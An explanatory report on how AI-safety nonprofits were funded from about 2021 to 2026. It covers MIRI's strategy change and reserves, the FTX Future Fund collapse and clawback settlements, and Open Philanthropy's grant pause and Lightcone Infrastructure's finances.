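MIRI changed direction in 2023. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon explained that MIRI had lost hope in alignment research and gained some hope in another approach. It thought alignment research, including its own, was progressing far too slowly to prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some staff more than they expected, which made them think dangerous AI might need few further advances.

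Meanwhile, the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. In March 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large new AI training runs. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Hundreds of scientists and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. MIRI still considered an international halt unlikely, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

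MIRI therefore adopted three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans, communication with a broad audience, and research, which it expected to give a lower priority than the other two. Bourgon had taken over running MIRI from Nate Soares, on trial from February 2023 and officially from June. In Gretta Duleba's *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (2023), Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. Duleba had joined to manage communications.

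One MIRI staff member disagreed with the change. In a note to Bourgon's update, they argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term and that the institute should employ more empirical researchers. They expected technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies to achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

MIRI did not need a donor's approval for any of this. The announced terms of the 2021 gift restricted when MIRI could spend the money but did not mention what work it should do. MIRI's legal status constrained it more, because American law limits how much a charity of its type can spend on influencing policy. Duleba gave this as a reason for not starting a policy division.

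The researchers had less freedom than the organisation. At the end of June 2024 MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the mathematical questions that Open Philanthropy had reviewed in 2016. According to *MIRI updates*, a newsletter from that month, the leadership considered keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's charitable status, with its own restricted funding, but decided against it.

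Abram Demski, a member of the team, described in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) losing much of the first half of the year's research time to discussions about the team's future, and later to grant applications and job hunting. In August, a little over a month after losing the job, Demski still had no funding and was asking readers for monthly donations. A reader pointed out that funding a salary would take hundreds of supporters at the highest level then on offer.

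MIRI had more than two years of reserves at the time, which protected the organisation but not these posts. A researcher who wants a secure job therefore needs to know how long a group will keep doing the same work, as well as how long its money will last. MIRI was recruiting for the new mission the same year, and in September MIRI (2024) announced two more researchers for its Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could regulate or halt AI development.

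### The appeal of 2025

MIRI planned to hold a fundraiser in 2024, its first since 2019, but dropped the idea because it still had about $16 million, which it calculated would last just over two years. This was more than it had expected to have, because its investments had risen and it thought it had spent less than planned. It projected that it would spend $5.6 million in 2024. Its tax filing later showed $6.5 million, perhaps because the two figures measure different things.

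MIRI now aimed to hold at least two years of reserves, up from one year in 2016 and a year and a half from 2017. It said a reserve of this size let it hire new staff, start long-term teams and projects, and choose when to put effort into fundraising. The higher target also meant it would ask for help sooner than under its old rules.

By the end of 2025 it expected to have spent about $7.1 million in the year and to have $10 million left. Its middle estimate for the 2026 budget was $8 million. It set the size of its appeal from these figures:

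Reserve target: 2 × $8M = $16M

Appeal: $16M − $10M = $6M

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised up to $1.6 million, but only to match donations dollar for dollar. To reach $6 million, MIRI therefore needed $4.4 million from donors. It also set a stretch target of $10 million, which would have raised its reserves to $20 million, enough for two years if it grew to the top of its projected range.

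Even if the appeal had failed completely, MIRI's $10 million would have paid for 15 months at the planned budget. But $5.6 million of the anonymous gift had become available that January, enough to cover nearly four fifths of the year's spending, and no more releases were scheduled after 2025.

Donors gave $1.8 million, about 41 percent of what MIRI had asked them for. With the full match, the total was $3.4 million. At MIRI's first count in January, donations came to just over $1.6 million, barely enough to claim the full match. Of that, $582,427 had arrived on the last day of the year. MIRI later added employer matches, late cheques and other gifts that counted toward December.

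MIRI called this its largest fundraiser ever, which is true only if the total includes matching funds, because donors gave about $2.5 million in the winter of 2017. The new money left MIRI with roughly $13.4 million, enough for 20 months at $8 million a year, which was still short of its target.

### The 2026 gifts and what they paid for

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the appeal. Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures gave $10 million shortly afterwards. Ignoring what MIRI spent in the meantime, its reserves had grown as follows:

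$10M + $3.4M + $2.9M + $10M = $26.3M

This would last about 3.3 years at $8 million a year, or 2.6 years at $10 million.

The appeal had left MIRI unsure whether it could add one or two people or "many more" to its communications team, which had about seven, counting Soares and Yudkowsky. On 10 December 2025 MIRI advertised for two to eight people, who would start joining within three months. The roles included a social media manager, a staff writer and an analyst to measure which arguments worked. MIRI expected to pay most of them $80,000 to $160,000, and an exceptional candidate much more.

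The difference between two hires and eight was large for a budget of $8 million. Two would add $0.3 million to $0.6 million a year and eight would add $1.3 million to $2.6 million, by McAleese's rule of thumb that an employee costs twice their salary. MIRI's middle budget had only $0.6 million to $1 million for new staff across the whole organisation. MIRI could have afforded eight hires within that sum only if they started late in the year or cost unusually little.

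The 2026 gifts removed most of this difficulty. MIRI could have spent an extra $2 million a year on new staff and still had more than two and a half years of reserves, so it was more confident about hiring. It had also expected to spend a lot of time raising money in 2026, which the gifts made unnecessary.

Some of the planned work has since appeared. MIRI had wanted someone to follow AI developments and the public response to them. On 30 June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news and commentary service, along with six new papers by the governance team. Some of this would probably have happened without the gifts. MIRI had planned to expand before they arrived, and in December 2025 *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (yams, Peter Barnett and colleagues, 2025) had already offered eight-week fellowships for 2026, partly to find full-time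 staff.

In its June update, MIRI promised "bigger, bolder plans" and linked them to the new donations, but it gave no figure for hires. A job board has carried an advertisement for MIRI's governance team, but the advertisement is undated and may be a copy of an older one. There is therefore better evidence of what MIRI expected than of how many people it has added.

### Freedom to change course, or a delayed test

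One way to read these years is that multi-year funding did what a research group would want it to do. In 2022 MIRI had no plan it was very confident in, but it could keep looking for one because it did not have to win a yearly renewal. It began 2023 with $23.8 million in net assets, so when public interest in AI risk rose, it could hire for communications and governance without first finding a sponsor.

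A more critical reading is that the money let MIRI avoid learning whether donors wanted the new work. From 2023 to 2025 it spent about $20.5 million, some of it still on research, before it made a formal appeal for the new mission. In 2024 it wrote that it did not know how many of its 2019 funders would support communication and policy, and it asked for donations partly to get an early sign, but it still did not know a year later.

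Donors also had little information to judge the programme by. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked for a list of recent projects, their costs and their results. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving a personal view, replied that the group wanted to try unusual things without exhaustively justifying each one, and that people who wanted to buy "a specific known product" should give MIRI less. Sabien thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. A funder deciding each year whether to renew might have demanded a fuller account much earlier, but it might also have rejected the unusual projects that MIRI existed to try.

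From 2022 to 2024, MIRI received $3.4 million from all donors combined, less than Open Philanthropy alone had given it in 2020. This fall in contributions after 2021 doesn't settle the matter, because MIRI was not running fundraisers, and people tend to give less to a group that has said it does not need money.

The 2025 appeal is better but mixed evidence. About 155 returning donors gave $1.1 million, 62 percent of the individual donations, so at least some earlier supporters accepted the change. Another 195 people gave for the first time. Together, the two groups gave less than half of what MIRI had asked for. MIRI suggested that a fall in cryptocurrency prices had reduced donations. But Yudkowsky and Soares had published a bestselling book about the danger of AI that September, which should have made it an unusually good time to ask.

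Moskovitz and the anonymous donor then gave $12.9 million of the $16.3 million that MIRI raised that winter, or 79 percent. Their support shows that a few rich donors valued the new mission by 2026. They might have refused in 2023, when MIRI had no book and its governance team had published little. If so, the earlier money gave MIRI time to produce work that donors could judge.

For 2021 and 2022, the favourable reading is more convincing, because MIRI had no new programme to present to donors. After mid-2023 it had one, and it could have tested support with a modest appeal while it still had plenty of money. It waited because its reserves were above target. The reserve rule limited the damage from waiting, since 15 months would have given MIRI time to shrink gradually if the appeal had failed.

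Records of what large donors told MIRI privately in 2023 and 2024 would best help decide between the readings. If several refused to fund the new mission and MIRI pursued it with money it already had, the 2021 gifts let it overrule its funders. If they were willing to fund it, the gifts mostly saved MIRI the trouble of applying. Records of which 2019 donors gave again in 2025, and how much, would also help, because MIRI's "returning" donors may include people who first gave after the change. None of this evidence would show whether MIRI was right to change its mission. Donors can be wrong about that too, and the success of a campaign for an international halt may take many years to judge.

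## The FTX Future Fund, 2022: promised grants that were never paid

MIRI could spend 2022 looking for a new strategy because it already had the money. Many people who won grants from the FTX Future Fund that year had not yet been paid when FTX failed, within nine months of the fund's launch. Others had been paid and then learned that they might have to return the money.

### Fast grants from one main donor

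The fund was part of the FTX Foundation, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. It opened at the end of February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By late June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). The Logic, a Canadian business news site, found that the total on the fund's website had reached $160 million by 1 September.

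The fund gave more than 100 outside people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. They recommended projects they knew about, and the fund's staff checked the recommendations for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually answering within 72 hours. The fund also held an open call. It received over 1,700 applications in three weeks and funded 4 percent of them. Staff chose the remaining grants themselves.

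| Who chose the grants | All grants and investments | Total | AI only | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M |
| Staff | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M |
| Whole fund | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

(The dollar figures do not add up exactly because the fund rounded them.)

AI accounted for 29 percent of the grants but 15 percent of the money. Much of the AI work was safety research. The mathematician Lionel Levine received $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University, and Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research. More than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer projects, mainly on AI safety. Over half of the AI money came through regrantors, and about two thirds of all regrants were for less than $50,000. Many of the AI recipients were probably individuals or new projects with little money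 in reserve.

A much larger figure circulated after the collapse. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a news summary, repeats a *New York Times* report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of that, $500 million went to Anthropic, which leaves about $30 million for all the others.

The fund's speed helped with recruitment. One regrantor offered Braden Leach, a law student, money to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to choose it over a pending offer from a law firm. Some of the jobs were meant to last for years. The Federation of American Scientists won $1 million to support a researcher and an assistant working on immigration and AI policy for three years.

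Applicants could not easily tell how much money the fund had. Howcroft (2023) reported in the Reuters story *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that the fund did not disclose an endowment and that Bankman-Fried was its main donor. The fund needed further money from a donor whose fortune came from the exchange, whereas a foundation with its own investments may be able to keep paying grants after its donor's business fails.

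### People still waiting for payment

In November 2022, the news site CoinDesk described a possible conflict of interest between FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers tried to withdraw their money, but FTX had already spent, invested or given away much of it. The fund's team resigned on 10 November (Fortune, 2022), and FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried is now serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud (Fortune, 2024).

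The team wrote in its resignation letter that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". The team also had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had supplied the fund's money, according to a second report by Fortune (2022).

A grantee with a binding agreement could try to claim the money in the bankruptcy as an unsecured creditor, meaning someone the company owes money to without having pledged property as security. An applicant who had only received encouragement from a regrantor had no claim. In June the fund had listed about $25 million in unsettled grants that it was likely to make soon. Applicants whose grants were still unsettled in November also had no legal right to payment.

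Most people with a good claim against FTX would still have been paid too late. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, could wait less than twelve weeks for money. FTX won court approval to repay its customers in full in October 2024, almost two years after it failed.

Kettnaker had begun a PhD in the philosophy of computer science in October 2022 and expected it to take four years. The fund had awarded him $158,000 towards annual fees of about £27,000 and a stipend of £18,000 a year. At the exchange rate of April 2023, this would have covered almost three years. He had received none of it by November but expected it in time for his first end-of-term bill. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source. He couldn't find one, so he asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February.

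A researcher who joined a small alignment group relying on an unpaid grant would have been in much the same position as Kettnaker, though Kettnaker's subject was not alignment. Small groups have published little about hires they cancelled or start dates they moved after the collapse. A lawyer who wrote guidance for grantees urged them to assume that FTX's lawyers would read anything they posted, which gave them a legal reason to keep quiet. People at affected AI groups told *The New York Times* about their worries anonymously. The lack of named cases is therefore weak evidence that these groups escaped harm.

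### Why people who had been paid could lose the money

When a company cannot pay all its debts, American bankruptcy law is meant to divide what is left fairly among its creditors. A gift the company made shortly before it failed leaves less for them, so the bankruptcy estate, which manages the company's property on their behalf, can ask a court to undo some past payments.

A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, a period that began in about mid-August 2022 for FTX. It is meant to stop a company that expects to fail from paying favoured creditors first. Most of the fund's grants were older, since it had announced $132 million of them by the end of June. For older payments, the estate could bring a fraudulent transfer claim, which normally reaches back two years and can reach further under some state laws. The fund was less than nine months old when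 FTX failed, so every payment fell within the two years.

The estate can recover a grant even if the recipient did nothing wrong. It can win by showing either that the company meant to cheat its creditors, or that the company was insolvent and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for its money. A research group may find it hard to defend a grant against the second claim, because an alignment paper does nothing to restore the donor's finances, even if it is valuable to the world.

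Many grants came from FTX's nonprofit foundation, which was not among the companies that filed for bankruptcy. If the foundation had got its money from one of the bankrupt companies, however, the estate could in some circumstances still pursue the grantees. A later recipient who gave value in good faith has a defence, so a researcher who had earned a salary from a grantee was much safer than the grantee.

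In February 2023, FTX asked people who had received money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month and warned that it might sue. Its announcement did not mention the Future Fund. Mark Felger, an American lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen people with grants of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted his firm. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait.

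For people with small grants, waiting was often reasonable. FTX and its related companies had made more than 1,200 charitable donations, and the estate's lawyers started with the largest. By spring 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing. They had also concluded that recovering the smallest donations would probably cost more than it brought in. But many people with grants under $50,000 received letters asking for the money, and they could not know how small a donation the lawyers would pursue.

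The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue. That deadline passed in November 2024, and the estate did not file to extend it, according to Longterm Wiki. A grantee was then probably safe from a suit under American law unless the estate had already sued or the grantee had signed a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline while the two sides negotiate. A demand letter did not pause it. Grantees in other countries may have to wait longer because some countries have longer limits, such as six years in New Zealand.

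### Groups that had spent the money

A group that had already spent its grant had to use other money for any repayment. GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities, had received $1.5 million of FTX money through the New Ventures Fund and had passed it on by May 2022. The FTX estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Ventures Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell agreed and returned $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, which protected the charities it had supported from any demand for repayment.

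GiveWell could do this because it had other money it was free to use. A ten-person research group that relies on restricted grants might have none, since it cannot use one funder's project money to repay another funder's creditors. General support can therefore protect a group from a donor's bankruptcy, but a clawback can use up the reserves the group was saving for salaries.

Some recipients repaid money they had largely spent. CarbonPlan, a climate research nonprofit, received an unsolicited $200,000 in 2021 and spent much of it on research into cryptocurrency-based carbon offsets (Freeman, 2024, *We're returning our unsolicited donation from FTX*). Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs online forums and offices for AI safety researchers, had received about $4 million and spent almost all of it when FTX failed. FTX's estate later brought a formal claim against it.

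The largest known settlement among these groups was with Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed projects including 80,000 Hours. In 2023 the charities agreed to pay the estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. According to comments on a post by Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the American charity's share was $22.54 million and the British one's was about $4.25 million. The estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. One commenter thought the 2018 payments would have been easier to defend because they were more than four years old when FTX failed.

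Effective Ventures said that no project would have to use new donations for the settlement. It paid part of the settlement from FTX's donations and the rest from gifts that other donors had agreed it could use. Even so, about $750,000 of the American charity's FTX money had been meant for the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual alignment researchers. That would have paid for about fifteen grants of $50,000. After the settlement, Effective Ventures decided to turn its projects into independent organisations, partly because of the problems that sharing one legal structure had caused that year.

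### Groups that still held it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human interests, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022 and had spent little of it. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) says that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whether or not the law required ARC to return it. ARC set aside the full sum until it knew how to return it responsibly. In 2024 it paid the money to the estate, minus legal and administrative costs.

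ARC called its own decision "particularly straightforward" because it still had most of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.25 million in general support for ARC over two years, and its grants list dates the award to November 2022. The matching amount and date suggest that this grant replaced the FTX money. ARC thought the moral question was harder for groups that had spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started and had poorer prospects of raising more.

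BERI, the California charity that had supported MIRI, was also in a fairly strong position. A forum entry edited by sawyer (2022) shows that by July BERI had received $100,000 from the Future Fund, over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and over $1.6 million from SFF across several years. The Future Fund's share was about 2 percent of the total. BERI returned its FTX money through a settlement and published the outcome because other grantees might face similar demands.

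In February 2022, the journalism nonprofit ProPublica announced that Building a Stronger Future, the family foundation of Bankman-Fried and his brother, would give it $5 million over three years for a team reporting on the pandemic and biosecurity (ProPublica, 2022). ProPublica had received the first $1.6 million when FTX failed, and it lost the remaining payments. PYMNTS's *Nonprofit Newsroom ProPublica to Return Grant From Bankman-Fried Foundation* reported that December that ProPublica had decided to return the $1.6 million.

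Returning money was voluntary at first, and some people questioned whether it would reach the customers who had lost it. While ARC waited, it could not spend $1.25 million on salaries or count it towards its runway. An individual who did the same with a year's living costs would have had to find another job.

### Emergency support

Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse. That month, when many of them were looking for a new funder, it also paused most other new grants in the same fields. It records $753,162 to help individuals with career transitions, which would have supported about fifteen people for a year at $50,000 each. This total understates its support for affected grantees because it excludes grants to organisations, which Open Philanthropy lists separately.

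Doctoral students who planned to work on AI safety had at least one other option. The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship offered up to five years of support, but its deadline was 15 November, four days after the bankruptcy, which left very little time to prepare an application.

### How a group can plan for a donor's failure

A multi-year promise is worth no more than the funder's ability to pay it. Suppose that the ten-person group described earlier has finished the first year of its three-year grant without any other gifts, which leaves it $0.75 million and about seven months of runway. If the funder fails, the group has to cover its full costs of $2.5 million a year:

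$0.75M ÷ $2.5M = 0.3 years, or about sixteen weeks

If the estate might also demand the first year's $1.25 million, the group could owe more than it has. Its director would have to decide whether to keep paying ten people with money that a court might later award to the estate.

A second donor helps only if it is likely to survive when the first one fails. Suppose two donors each provide half of a group's budget, and each has a 5 percent chance of failing in any year. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of losing both in one year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. If both donors depend on the same asset and always fail together, the chance is 5 percent, twenty times higher. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the group is much more likely to have to close in the second.

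A researcher can have several funders and still face this risk. The Future Fund gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy for its own grantmaking and also gave money to the Long-Term Future Fund, while its regrantors supported projects directly. A researcher with grants from all of these would have listed several funders but still been partly exposed to the failure of one exchange. The two large gifts MIRI received in 2021 also came from cryptocurrency holders, and the OpenAI and Anthropic shares behind much of the next round of AI safety funding could also lose value together.

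*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* advises organisations to vet their donors carefully. Although a small research group could hardly have uncovered a fraud that FTX hid from its own customers, it could have learned that the fund disclosed no endowment and relied mainly on one person. It could also have asked which legal entity would pay, when it would pay, and whether it already held the money.

These checks matter for one-year grants too. Kettnaker had not received his first payment, so a shorter award would not have protected him. He would have been safer if the fund had paid before he enrolled. The estate might then have asked for the money back, but its lawyers cared most about the largest donations, and he would have had much longer to find replacement funding. For a small group making its first hire on a new grant, the easiest precaution is to set the start date after the first payment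 clears. At Open Philanthropy's typical payment speed for American nonprofits in 2024, this would delay the start by about three weeks.

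## Open Philanthropy's pause and Lightcone Infrastructure: how a solvent funder withdraws

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX and still expected to spend billions of dollars over the coming decades. Even so, in November 2022 it paused most new grants in biosecurity, risks from advanced AI, and the growth of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. It called these areas "longtermist" because they concern humanity's long-run future.

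FTX's failure had left many projects without a funder, so Open Philanthropy expected more requests. Its capital had also shrunk, partly because shares in Meta, which Moskovitz co-founded as Facebook, had fallen. More people were entering these fields, and Open Philanthropy's spending was rising. It knew it had to raise its funding bar but did not yet know by how much.

During the pause, Open Philanthropy kept its calls for applications open but postponed evaluating most applications. It still paid existing commitments, made some urgent grants that seemed clearly good enough, and promised money where a gap would badly disrupt a core grantee's work. It expected to ask many other applicants to wait about a month and to fund them within three. A group halfway through a multi-year grant therefore lost nothing immediately, but one whose grant ended that winter had to live on its reserves or hope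 that Open Philanthropy considered it a core grantee.

### Setting the new bar

The pause ended around the turn of the year. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023), Holden Karnofsky described how Open Philanthropy chose its new funding bar, a process he called "a very messy, pragmatic exercise".

Team leads first ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months. They used rough estimates of impact and intuition to decide which of any two grants they would make if they could make only one. Karnofsky merged their lists, mostly deferring to their judgement. The ranking also included some grants by FTX's funders. In some cases they ranked parts of a grant separately, because the first $1 million might do much more good than the next. A group well above the bar could therefore still get a smaller renewal.

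The next step was to decide how much to spend each year. Karnofsky worked out what constant yearly amount would use up the available capital in 20 or 50 years. If the capital earns a real return of *r* a year, the share of the initial capital that a funder can spend each year for *n* years is:

*r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

At a 5 percent return, a $1 billion fund could spend about $80 million (8 percent) a year for 20 years or $55 million (5.5 percent) a year for 50. The amounts are fairly close because investment returns would supply about $50 million in the first year either way. If the funder spent slightly less than 5 percent a year, the money would never run out.

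Open Philanthropy then divided the ranked grants into tiers, with the best in tier 1, and considered what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. It decided to fund everything in tiers 1 through 4, and tier 5 grants under some conditions, such as when they took little time to investigate. Because the funding bar might rise again, staff were to be wary of implying very long-term support for tier 5 projects.

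About 40 percent of the grant dollars from the previous 18 months would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70 percent for tier 5 or better. Karnofsky suggested 55 percent as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would still be funded. A reader counted 142 grants worth about $235 million in that period, which would put roughly $70 million in tier 5. The ten largest grants made up more than half of the total, so the share of groups that fell below the bar may have been very different from the share of dollars.

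Open Philanthropy was solvent and could have spent more. Karnofsky wrote that its spending could roughly double before it would be on course to use up its capital in 20 years. Assuming a 5 percent return, that implies it was spending about 4 percent of its capital a year, which it could have kept up indefinitely. But it expected good projects to multiply faster than its money over the next few years, so it saved money for them by turning down some projects it had previously thought worth funding.

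Some readers thought this was too cautious for a funder that believed very powerful AI might arrive within 20 years. Open Philanthropy replied that it might want extra capital for a "crunch time" shortly before such AI arrived, when it would be clearer what to do. It also thought even a 10 to 25 percent chance that such AI would take longer was some reason to hold money back.

Open Philanthropy has since sped up its giving considerably. By the reader's count, it was giving about $157 million a year to all three areas before the pause, while in 2025 it gave over $400 million for AI safety alone. The growth it had saved for arrived, but that would have been little help to a group that lost its grant in 2023 and had already let its researchers go.

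### Lightcone's expansion and its empty bank account

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, websites where many alignment researchers publish and criticise each other's work. It provides services to researchers more than it does research, but its core team has fewer than ten people and it has depended on the same few funders as the research groups.

In September 2022, two months before the pause, Open Philanthropy awarded Lightcone $4.5 million over two years in general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure*. FTX gave Lightcone about $4 million the same year. Lightcone was already running offices for researchers in Berkeley and, with money plentiful, it bought a hotel there for $16.5 million, planning to turn it into Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and research programmes. FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively and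 put up a $1 million deposit for the purchase. The sale closed on 4 November, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

Lightcone spent about $10.5 million in the year to mid-2023. Renovating the campus cost $6.25 million, about half of which added to the property's value. The offices and a related project cost $2.25 million, LessWrong cost $1.2 million, and the rest went to administration and smaller projects.

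After paying for the renovation, Lightcone "had completely ran out of money" by early 2023, in Habryka's words, and it stayed in the red until about the third quarter. Open Philanthropy's two-year award averaged $2.25 million a year, less than a quarter of what Lightcone was spending. Even a firm multi-year commitment can't protect a group that has signed much larger contracts while relying on another donor's money.

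Lightcone announced on 14 March 2023 that it was closing the offices (LessWrong, *Lightcone Infrastructure*). Money was probably not the only reason, since Lightcone's staff also spent a long time after FTX's collapse reconsidering what they should be doing. But the offices were an obvious thing to cut because they used only half of one core employee's time and one contractor, so Lightcone could save a lot of money without losing many of its own people.

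It kept LessWrong, and it finished the campus, which it could rent out. Its plan for the following year came to $3 million after rental income:

| Planned cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nine core staff | $1.6M |
| Mortgage interest | $1.0M |
| Remaining renovation | $0.7M |
| Maintenance and supplies | $0.6M |
| Software | $0.1M |
| Rent from other groups | −$1.0M |
| **Needed from donors** | **$3.0M** |

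Lightcone asked for between $3 million and $6 million. Habryka said that if its budget doubled, it would hire only slightly faster, because he thought many organisations fail by hiring too quickly. The extra money would mostly have extended its runway, which would have let it take more risks. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who had given to MIRI two years earlier, and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, each gave Lightcone $1 million.

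### Paying back FTX

While it was looking for this money, Lightcone faced a claim from FTX's bankruptcy estate. It offered the estate about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. The estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer and in 2024 filed a complaint for about $5 million. That figure included the $1 million hotel deposit. Habryka said Lightcone had never owned the deposit and had tried to help the estate recover it from the company holding it.

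Lightcone had not answered some of the estate's early messages. Habryka spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and every lawyer he interviewed advised waiting. He later called this advice "kind of a mistake". He had also asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and SFF gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's other debts.

By late 2024 Lightcone had settled for $1.7 million, a little over 40 percent of the grants it had received. Its legal fees were about $600,000, another 15 percent. Jaan Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation supplied the settlement money, but most of it was an advance on future donations. Tallinn expected to pay only half of whatever SFF recommended for Lightcone until the withheld half reached $1.29 million. If SFF recommended $1 million a year, Lightcone would receive $500,000 a year for a little over two and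 a half years.

GiveWell had repaid its share of FTX money from unrestricted funds it already held. Lightcone had no such funds, so it gave up part of its future income from its most reliable remaining funder.

### Two steps out

Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* dates Open Philanthropy's second award to October 2023. The award was worth $2.96 million over two years. According to Open Philanthropy, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and the other $370,000 was an exit grant for the rest of Lightcone's work.

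The larger part averaged about $1.3 million a year, slightly more than LessWrong had cost the year before, so Open Philanthropy was still willing to pay roughly the full cost of the website while it stopped supporting other projects. The exit grant equalled only about six weeks of Lightcone's $3 million budget, or less than half of one year's mortgage interest. It gave Lightcone clear notice that this support was ending, but not much money to adapt with.

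The second step ended support for LessWrong too. By late 2024 Open Philanthropy's main donor, Good Ventures, would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. Lightcone said that Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for "rationality community building", meaning support for the LessWrong community, which tries to improve how people reason. It said the underlying concern was possible harm to Moskovitz's reputation, and that most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety still thought LessWrong was well worth funding.

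Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who had worked on several of its grants to Lightcone, gave a more limited explanation. Good Ventures had left this broad area, so Open Philanthropy never decided whether to continue funding Lightcone or how much to give. Rose thought LessWrong had been very good for AI safety, but guessed that the returns on extra funding diminished perhaps three to ten times faster there than at many other grantees. Rose did not know what Open Philanthropy would have decided.

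The two accounts agree that the donor's choice of field ended the funding, and that Open Philanthropy had not found Lightcone's work poor. The claim about reputation comes from Lightcone. Good Ventures' public statement was much more general, and Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, complained that it "says almost nothing of substance". Given Rose's uncertainty, Lightcone might have received a smaller grant even if Good Ventures had stayed.

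When Lightcone appealed for money that winter, it did not mention an exit grant for LessWrong. The 2023 award was nominally for two years and had almost a year left, which Open Philanthropy may have seen as enough notice. But Lightcone had only about $200,000 in the bank, so it had already spent nearly everything it had received. A two-year grant gives a group two years to adjust only if the group makes the money last that long.

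### Surviving on other donors, 2024 to 2026

In late 2024 Lightcone needed about $3 million for the next twelve months. Its ordinary costs exceeded its expected income by $1.9 million, and it owed another $1 million in mortgage interest from November, which it had persuaded the lender to postpone until March.

Donors gave just over $2 million. More money from SFF and a grant from the Effective Altruism (EA) Infrastructure Fund let Lightcone make the postponed payment in 2025. Otherwise it would have borrowed against a neighbouring building it owned, worth about $1 million, at interest rates it considered poor.

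By then the campus nearly paid for itself. In 2025 Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million, including that year's interest, and earned about $3.2 million from events. Lightcone used donations for the remaining $400,000, for about $1.7 million of spending on LessWrong and other projects, and for the postponed interest:

$0.4M + $1.7M + $1.0M = $3.1M

This almost exactly matched that year's donations, so Lightcone built up no reserve. In December 2025 it had less than a month of runway. It needed about $2 million to continue as before in 2026, and it expected to shut down and start selling Lighthaven if it could not raise $1.4 million or get fairly firm promises of more. SFF offered to add 12.5 cents to each dollar donated, up to $325,000. Lightcone had applied for 25 cents, but Tallinn was still withholding half of its SFF money to recover the settlement.

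By June 2026, the donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) showed $1,457,155 towards the $2 million goal. That was barely above the amount Lightcone needed to survive, although some donors may have given by other routes. Lighthaven was also losing its biggest customer, MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. MATS had paid about $1.2 million to use the campus for five months of 2025 and was moving to its own building. Lightcone still expected Lighthaven's revenue to rise slightly in 2026, because most other events brought in more per day.

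Lightcone's staff and plans have shrunk since 2023. Its late 2024 budget listed six core staff, down from nine, though it counted some software and accounting staff separately. Lightcone aims to pay about 70 percent of what its people could earn in industry, and by 2025 it had not raised salaries for some time. It put off plans for a research institute modelled on Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, partly because of the FTX lawsuit. In 2025 it did less work on software that helps funders choose grants, largely for lack of money.

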